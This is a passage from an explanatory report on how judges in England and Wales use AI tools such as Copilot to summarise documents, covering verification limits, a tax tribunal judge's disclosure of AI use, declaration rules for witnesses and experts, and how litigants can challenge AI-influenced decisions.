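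Judges in the focus groups saw both benefits and risks in using AI to read documents. One was certain that it could save 10% of a judge's time by reading the paperwork and suggesting a short summary and the right answer. Another feared that people would stop going to the source documents and so miss the unexpected page that does not fit. A third had tried Copilot on a group of documents and would not trust it to summarise anything unfamiliar. Although tools have improved considerably since those discussions in 2025, a judge still cannot tell from a summary alone whether it is complete.

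A written rule does not guarantee that anyone will check AI output. Williams describes an American law firm that required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams thinks courts and professional bodies often impose review duties because they lack evidence about how tools perform. Williams also thinks a signature shows that somebody reviewed a document, not that the review worked.

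The objection applies to some tasks much more than others. In the Los Angeles study, the assistant saved about 30% or more of the time on requirements that meant searching several pages for a particular fact. For example, when it quoted the date of the last payment and highlighted it on the page, a student could confirm it in seconds. On the chain of ownership, the saving was 18% and could have been due to chance. Worledge and colleagues therefore suggest using AI where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce it.

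Judges have many tasks of this kind. A tool can find the repair clause in a 90-page lease, list every document that mentions a particular meeting, or identify the differences between two versions of a contract. It can also suggest clearer wording for a paragraph the judge has written, and the judge knows at once whether the meaning has changed. Quebec's courts make a similar distinction. Lee reports that their new guidelines allow judges to use AI to revise or translate their own text, do administrative work and locate information in a specified set of sources, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons.

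When a judge uses a tool to search a lease for a repair clause, the judge can quickly check any clause it finds by reading that clause. If the tool finds none, the judge can verify the result only by reading the whole lease. A judge should therefore be much more reluctant to rely on a result that something is not there.

Summaries are harder to defend as a way of saving time, but they may still improve the judge's work. A judge could read the documents first, then use the summary to look for missed points. Highlighting the original documents may be better still, since Nielsen and colleagues found that it saved time when summaries did not. It also keeps the judge reading the evidence itself, with the unmarked paragraphs still visible.

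A fair comparison must also account for how people read without AI. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt case. In a sample of 92 cases in which creditors had requested default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent it, none of which the court had rejected. A rushed judge who checks a tool's quotations may do better than a rushed judge working alone, even if neither does as well as a judge with plenty of time.

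That argument supports using AI to reduce mistakes, but it holds only if judges keep enough time to check. Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification burdensome, including declining the work, or verifying only part of an output and accepting the remaining risk. A judge generally cannot decline a case because the bundle is long, and accepting unverified material would break the rule. The judge can still work without the tool, verify everything, or use the tool only for tasks that are easy to check. If court managers list more cases each day because they expect AI to save time, the judge will have less time to verify everything or work without the tool.

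## What parties and the public are told, and how AI use can be challenged

Judges in England and Wales do not normally have to tell the parties that they used AI to prepare a judgment. The October 2025 guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says that judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, then calls generative AI a potentially useful "secondary tool". An AI summary therefore has much the same status as a judicial assistant's note, which the parties do not normally see. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the guidance gives no examples.

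The guidance says lawyers who use AI responsibly usually need not mention it either, depending on the context. But if a document from a litigant without a lawyer looks like a chatbot wrote it, the judge may ask about this and what checks the litigant made. The guidance does not provide for litigants to ask judges whether they used AI or what checks they made.

Rose quotes the position statement's commitment to "transparency, to maintain public confidence and uphold open justice". Open justice is the principle that courts should sit in public and explain their decisions, so that anybody can scrutinise them. The commitment could mean telling the public which tools judges use and how well they work, or telling a party whether a judge used one in their case. The judges probably mainly meant general information, because the scope paragraph treats transparency as something for senior judges to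 work on with officials. It is unclear whether the statement also requires disclosure in individual cases.

### A tax judge's disclosure

At least one judge, Christopher McNall, has told the parties anyway that he had used AI, in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) in August 2025. It appears to be the first published UK decision of its kind, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*.

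The case consisted of 11 appeals over capital gains tax, with about £15m at stake. The trusts were resident in the UK for part of a year and in New Zealand or Mauritius for the rest, when they made their gains. The taxpayers said they had lost some early correspondence, and they applied for five categories of documents from HMRC, the tax authority. McNall decided the application without a hearing. He ordered HMRC to search again for tax returns and certain forms, and to disclose relevant letters exchanged with the taxpayers, their representatives and the trustees between 2000 and 2009. He refused the request for HMRC's internal papers.

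In a postscript, McNall explained that he had used AI "principally" to summarise the documents, and named Copilot Chat as the private tool available to judges. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He wrote that the judgment applied to the arguments and the order was "entirely mine". The Irish Legal News headline overstates his use of AI, because he described the summaries, not the ruling, as a first draft. The word "principally" does leave room for some other, smaller use.

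McNall thought the application suited AI because it was a self-contained procedural matter and the written material contained everything he needed. He had heard no witnesses and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He also relied on a 2024 practice direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals told judges to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions quickly. He repeated the guidance's line about preparatory work, but considered it appropriate "in this case" to say what he had done. It was his first decision using AI, and he did not suggest that judges should always disclose their use of it.

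Brendan McGurk, a senior barrister, called the ruling "in all other respects an unremarkable case management decision" (McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*). The decision could still affect the taxpayers' case, because one of their arguments was that HMRC could not now deny that they had made valid claims for tax relief, and the missing letters might help them prove this.

McNall showed that the decision was his own by citing a test that the Upper Tribunal had set out earlier that year. The test requires that a fair reading of a decision make it clear that the judge "brought their own independent judgment to bear". His ruling easily meets it. He noticed that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, considered several explanations for gaps in HMRC's case, and settled on a position between those of the two sides. But a current language model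 could write equally specific reasons, so it has become easier for a judge to pass the test without exercising independent judgment. Readers can assess the quality of the reasoning from the text, but they can't tell whether it was the judge's own.

In the postscript, the judge named the tool, stated its main task and said he had checked the results. He did not include the summaries, and the postscript came with the decision, too late for the parties to comment on them. That mattered little here because the documents were mostly the parties' own submissions, so each side could compare the ruling with what it had written. In a trial with thousands of pages of evidence, the parties would know from a similar postscript that the summaries might have left something out, but they would have no help finding it.

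### "Delegated by Default?"

*Delegated by default?*, Natalie Byrom's November 2026 report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, examined the courts' use of private technology. Byrom, a former technology adviser to HMCTS, found limited public information on how the judges' Copilot was found to be safe, what it was for, who monitored it and how a litigant could object to its use. Copilot's uses had emerged "piecemeal through guidance, policy documents and judicial speeches", according to a passage quoted in Hilborne (2026), *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*.

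Public information about AI in the courts is scattered across several sources. Birss described the redaction tool in a speech to City solicitors, a minister gave the number of Copilot licences in a parliamentary answer, and a newspaper reported what the training materials for immigration judges contained. The current guidance no longer names Copilot Chat, so a litigant who reads it will not learn which product judges have.

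According to Hilborne, Byrom also points out that Microsoft warns against using Copilot where a person's legal status or rights are at stake. Almost everything a family judge decides affects somebody's rights. The judiciary could answer that Copilot only helps with the reading and that it is the judge's decision that affects those rights. That answer holds if the judge checks the summary properly. But if a summary leaves out a parent's best evidence and the judge misses the omission, Copilot has affected the parent's rights in the way the warning describes.

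She argues more broadly that the government and HMCTS used to favour technology that the public sector built and owned, and have moved away from it without ever deciding to. She blames tight budgets, the disappointing results of the £1bn court reform programme and the speed of generative AI. She thinks regulation has not kept up and has left "a patchwork of protections". Her recommendations cover governance, transparency and consumer protection, according to ExChange Wales.

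The steering group and list of piloted uses in the position statement, issued a month earlier, partly address her criticism of Copilot. It is much less clear whether a litigant could use the group's route for escalating concerns, which Scottish Legal News mentions only briefly, or what would happen to the case in the meantime.

### Declarations by witnesses and experts

The Civil Justice Council wants some people to declare more about their AI use than judges do. Its final report of 29 October 2026 recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their trial statements, to ensure that they give evidence in their own words. Legal Futures reported that the council was concerned with the result rather than the tool. A witness who used AI to correct spelling could therefore probably sign the declaration, but one who asked it to make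 the account more persuasive could not.

Expert witnesses would make a similar declaration, with enough detail for the other side and the court to test their evidence. A surveyor who used AI to estimate repair costs, for example, might have to name the tool and explain which figures came from it. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that a judge had already told experts to be open about their use of AI.

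Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in documents such as skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's case), as long as the document names the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it. The council recommends a practice direction that brings the rules together. It also wants urgent work on guidance for litigants without lawyers, who were outside the working group's remit.

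### Should judges have a matching duty?

Birss chaired the working group that recommended these declarations, and had issued the position statement three weeks earlier. The two policies are easier to reconcile if judges resemble lawyers more than witnesses. A judge does not give evidence, so there is no personal recollection for AI to contaminate. Like a lawyer, a judge puts their name on the document and takes responsibility for it.

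The comparison has a weakness, because neither side sees the judge's summary. An opponent has the time and motive to attack a lawyer's skeleton argument, and the court can punish the lawyer for inventing a case. Making a named person responsible therefore protects the parties less when that person is the judge. The council's reason for making experts explain their use of AI is that others must be able to test the work, and this applies quite well to judges too.

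AEAJ (2025), a paper on AI in judicial work from the association of European administrative judges, calls for AI results to be "transparent and openly debatable". In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* lists contestability and procedural fairness as one principle and transparency and open justice as another. Courts could meet the transparency principle by publishing general information about their tools, but a party cannot easily contest an AI-generated summary without knowing that it exists.

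There are good arguments against a broad duty of disclosure. Judges already give reasons, and a party can challenge bad reasons whether a person or a program suggested them. The questions a judge asks a tool may also reveal provisional thinking. A request to list the weaknesses in the tenant's evidence would look biased on its own, even if the judge had asked the same about the landlord's. Losing parties would search disclosures for grounds of appeal, which would add work to courts that already have large backlogs. And if most judges came to use AI, parties would learn almost nothing from a standard sentence saying so.

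Those arguments are convincing against publishing every prompt, but weaker against a narrow duty to disclose AI use. Judges could follow the council's approach and disclose it only when the tool has selected or organised evidence they relied on, as in a summary, chronology or list of issues. They would not need to mention a tool that suggested clearer wording. McNall's explanation took eight short paragraphs, but most judges could explain their use in two sentences.

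Sending both sides an AI chronology or list of issues before the hearing would be better still. In the eviction case described earlier, an AI summary stated that the tenant had paid nothing since January, although the rent account recorded a £400 payment in April. The tenant or her adviser could spot that mistake in minutes, and the judge could correct it before deciding anything. Litigants without lawyers would catch fewer errors, and judges would have to withhold documents shaped by their own questions. But the check would be made by people who know the facts, and it would take the court very little work.

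A duty to declare AI use would be less effective for judges who use tools without permission, since a judge who had pasted documents into an unapproved chatbot would be unlikely to declare it. According to a report published by the Nuffield Foundation, judges' informal use of AI also falls outside any design or pilot process.

### Transparency records and freedom of information

Central government has a separate scheme for publishing information about AI, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments and agencies that deliver public services must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. Each record covers who owns the tool, what it does, how it works, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the organisation has identified.

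The scheme applies only partly to court tools. The Ministry of Justice and HMCTS are within its scope, but the judiciary is not a government department. HMCTS's email-sorting software probably has too little influence on decisions to need a record. A tool that summarises evidence for judges is more likely to need one, because the standard covers tools that assist human decisions as well as tools that make decisions themselves. A general assistant such as Copilot is hard to classify because it might be used both to write a staff rota and to summarise a witness statement.

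A record would supply much of the general information that Byrom found lacking, but it would not tell the tenant whether a judge had used a tool in her case. The judges could voluntarily adopt the same format for every approved tool, and add the date of the last test and an address for complaints.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has a similar limit, because the judiciary is not a public authority under it. Anyone can ask the ministry or HMCTS for contracts and test results, although exemptions may apply. The Act also covers HMRC, which a tribunal has ordered to disclose whether it used AI in handling claims for research and development tax relief. According to Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, this gives taxpayers a new way to challenge decisions that seem formulaic or automated.

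### Correcting a judgment and appealing

Suppose the tenant loses and suspects that the judge relied on the faulty summary. She has to show that something is wrong with the decision. She does not have to prove that the judge used AI, though its use may help to explain how the decision went wrong.

| Route | What the party must show | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the judge | A slip or clear mistake, normally before the order becomes final | A corrected judgment or, occasionally, a different result |
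| Appeal in a civil case | The decision was wrong, or unjust because of a serious irregularity | A new decision or another hearing |
| Appeal to the Upper Tribunal | An error of law | A new decision or another hearing |
| Judicial review | Unlawful action by a public body or lower court, usually with no other adequate remedy | An order cancelling the decision or policy |
| Conduct complaint | Personal misconduct by the judge | Disciplinary action, but no change to the judgment |

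The cheapest way to challenge a mistake in a judgment is to ask the judge to correct it. In the higher courts, judges often send the lawyers a confidential draft so that they can point out obvious mistakes, and a judge can reconsider a decision until the order is final. For example, if the judgment states that a tenant has paid nothing since January, she can point to an April payment in the rent account.

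An appeal is harder. In most civil cases the tenant needs permission to appeal, and she must usually show a real prospect of success to get it. She normally has 21 days to apply, though the taxpayers and HMRC had 56 days in the McNall case. The £400 mistake would be easy to prove, but she would also have to show that it affected the decision. If she owed £6,000, the judge might have ordered her eviction anyway.

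Omissions are the hardest errors to appeal. In *Volpi v Volpi* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that an appeal court must assume the trial judge considered all the evidence unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise, so a judgment's silence about a document does not prove that the judge overlooked it. This is sensible when judges read the evidence themselves, because no judgment can mention everything. It works badly if the judge read an AI summary that left out, for example, a council inspector's letter supporting a tenant. The tenant would have to argue that the letter was so important that any judge who had read it would have dealt with it.

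Disclosure would help her most at this point. If the judgment stated that an AI tool had summarised the bundle, and she could show that the summary left out the letter, she would have a much better reason to question the assumption. Without disclosure she has few ways to find this out. English courts do not compel judges to give evidence about how they reached their decisions, and data protection law does not entitle her to the summary. She could ask the judge, but the guidance does not require an answer.

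For a party who suspects that AI wrote the judge's reasons, the closest precedent is probably *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), in which a judge had copied most of a judgment from the winning side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly criticised the practice but dismissed the appeal because it was satisfied that the judge had considered the issues for himself. By analogy, proof that Copilot drafted the reasons might not be enough to overturn the decision. The appellant would need signs that the judge had not thought about the case, such as a made-up authority or a failure to answer the main argument.

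Appeals from the First-tier Tribunal to the Upper Tribunal are limited to points of law, but under *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) a factual mistake can count as an error of law. The mistake must concern an uncontentious and objectively verifiable fact, the appellant and their advisers must not be responsible for it, and it must have played a material part in the tribunal's reasoning. If an asylum decision states that the applicant mentioned one detention, but his interview transcript records two, the transcript proves that he mentioned the second detention but does not prove that it happened. He might do better to argue that the judge failed to consider important evidence, which is also an error of law.

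The Court of Appeal overturns a conviction only if it considers the conviction unsafe. An appeal might succeed if an AI summary caused the judge to leave part of the defence out of the summing-up, but would probably fail if the defence barrister had made the point clearly to the jury.

### Judicial review

In judicial review, the High Court examines whether a public body or a lower court has acted lawfully. It can review magistrates' courts and some decisions of the Crown Court, but not its own decisions. It usually expects people to appeal instead if they can. The claimant must act promptly, and normally within three months. An appeal would be the proper route for the tenant.

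Judicial review may be more useful against the decision to introduce a tool. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. A refugee charity could make a similar argument if the ministry introduced a transcription tool in asylum appeals without checking how well it transcribed different accents.

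The equality duty does not apply to judges acting judicially, so the charity would have to challenge the ministry or HMCTS and show that their checks were legally inadequate. Public bodies must explain their decisions candidly to the court in judicial review, so even a failed claim might reveal accuracy figures that the ministry has not published. It is less certain whether a court would review the steering group's own approval of a tool, and the judges hearing the claim would be in the uncomfortable position of judging a policy made by their leaders.

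### Complaints about a judge's conduct

The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office handles complaints about judges' personal conduct. Complaints about tribunal judges usually go to the president of the relevant chamber. Neither can change a judgment or investigate whether it was right. The complainant normally has three months to complain and must identify specific misconduct. The Lady Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor can impose penalties ranging from formal advice to removal from office.

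A judge who approved an inaccurate summary has probably made a mistake that only an appeal can correct. Pasting a child's psychological report into a public chatbot looks much more like misconduct, especially if the judge had been trained not to do it. Using an unapproved tool falls between the two, and because the position statement is policy and not law, a breach would not automatically amount to misconduct. A complainant would struggle to prove any of this from the judgment alone. The judiciary might be able to find a record of what the judge typed on its own systems, but those systems would not show what the judge did on a personal phone.

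All these routes depend on someone having a reason to complain. If the tenant wins despite the faulty summary, she has nothing to appeal and no obvious reason to accuse the judge of misconduct. The tool could then make the same mistake in the next tenant's case, unless the judge noticed and reported it.
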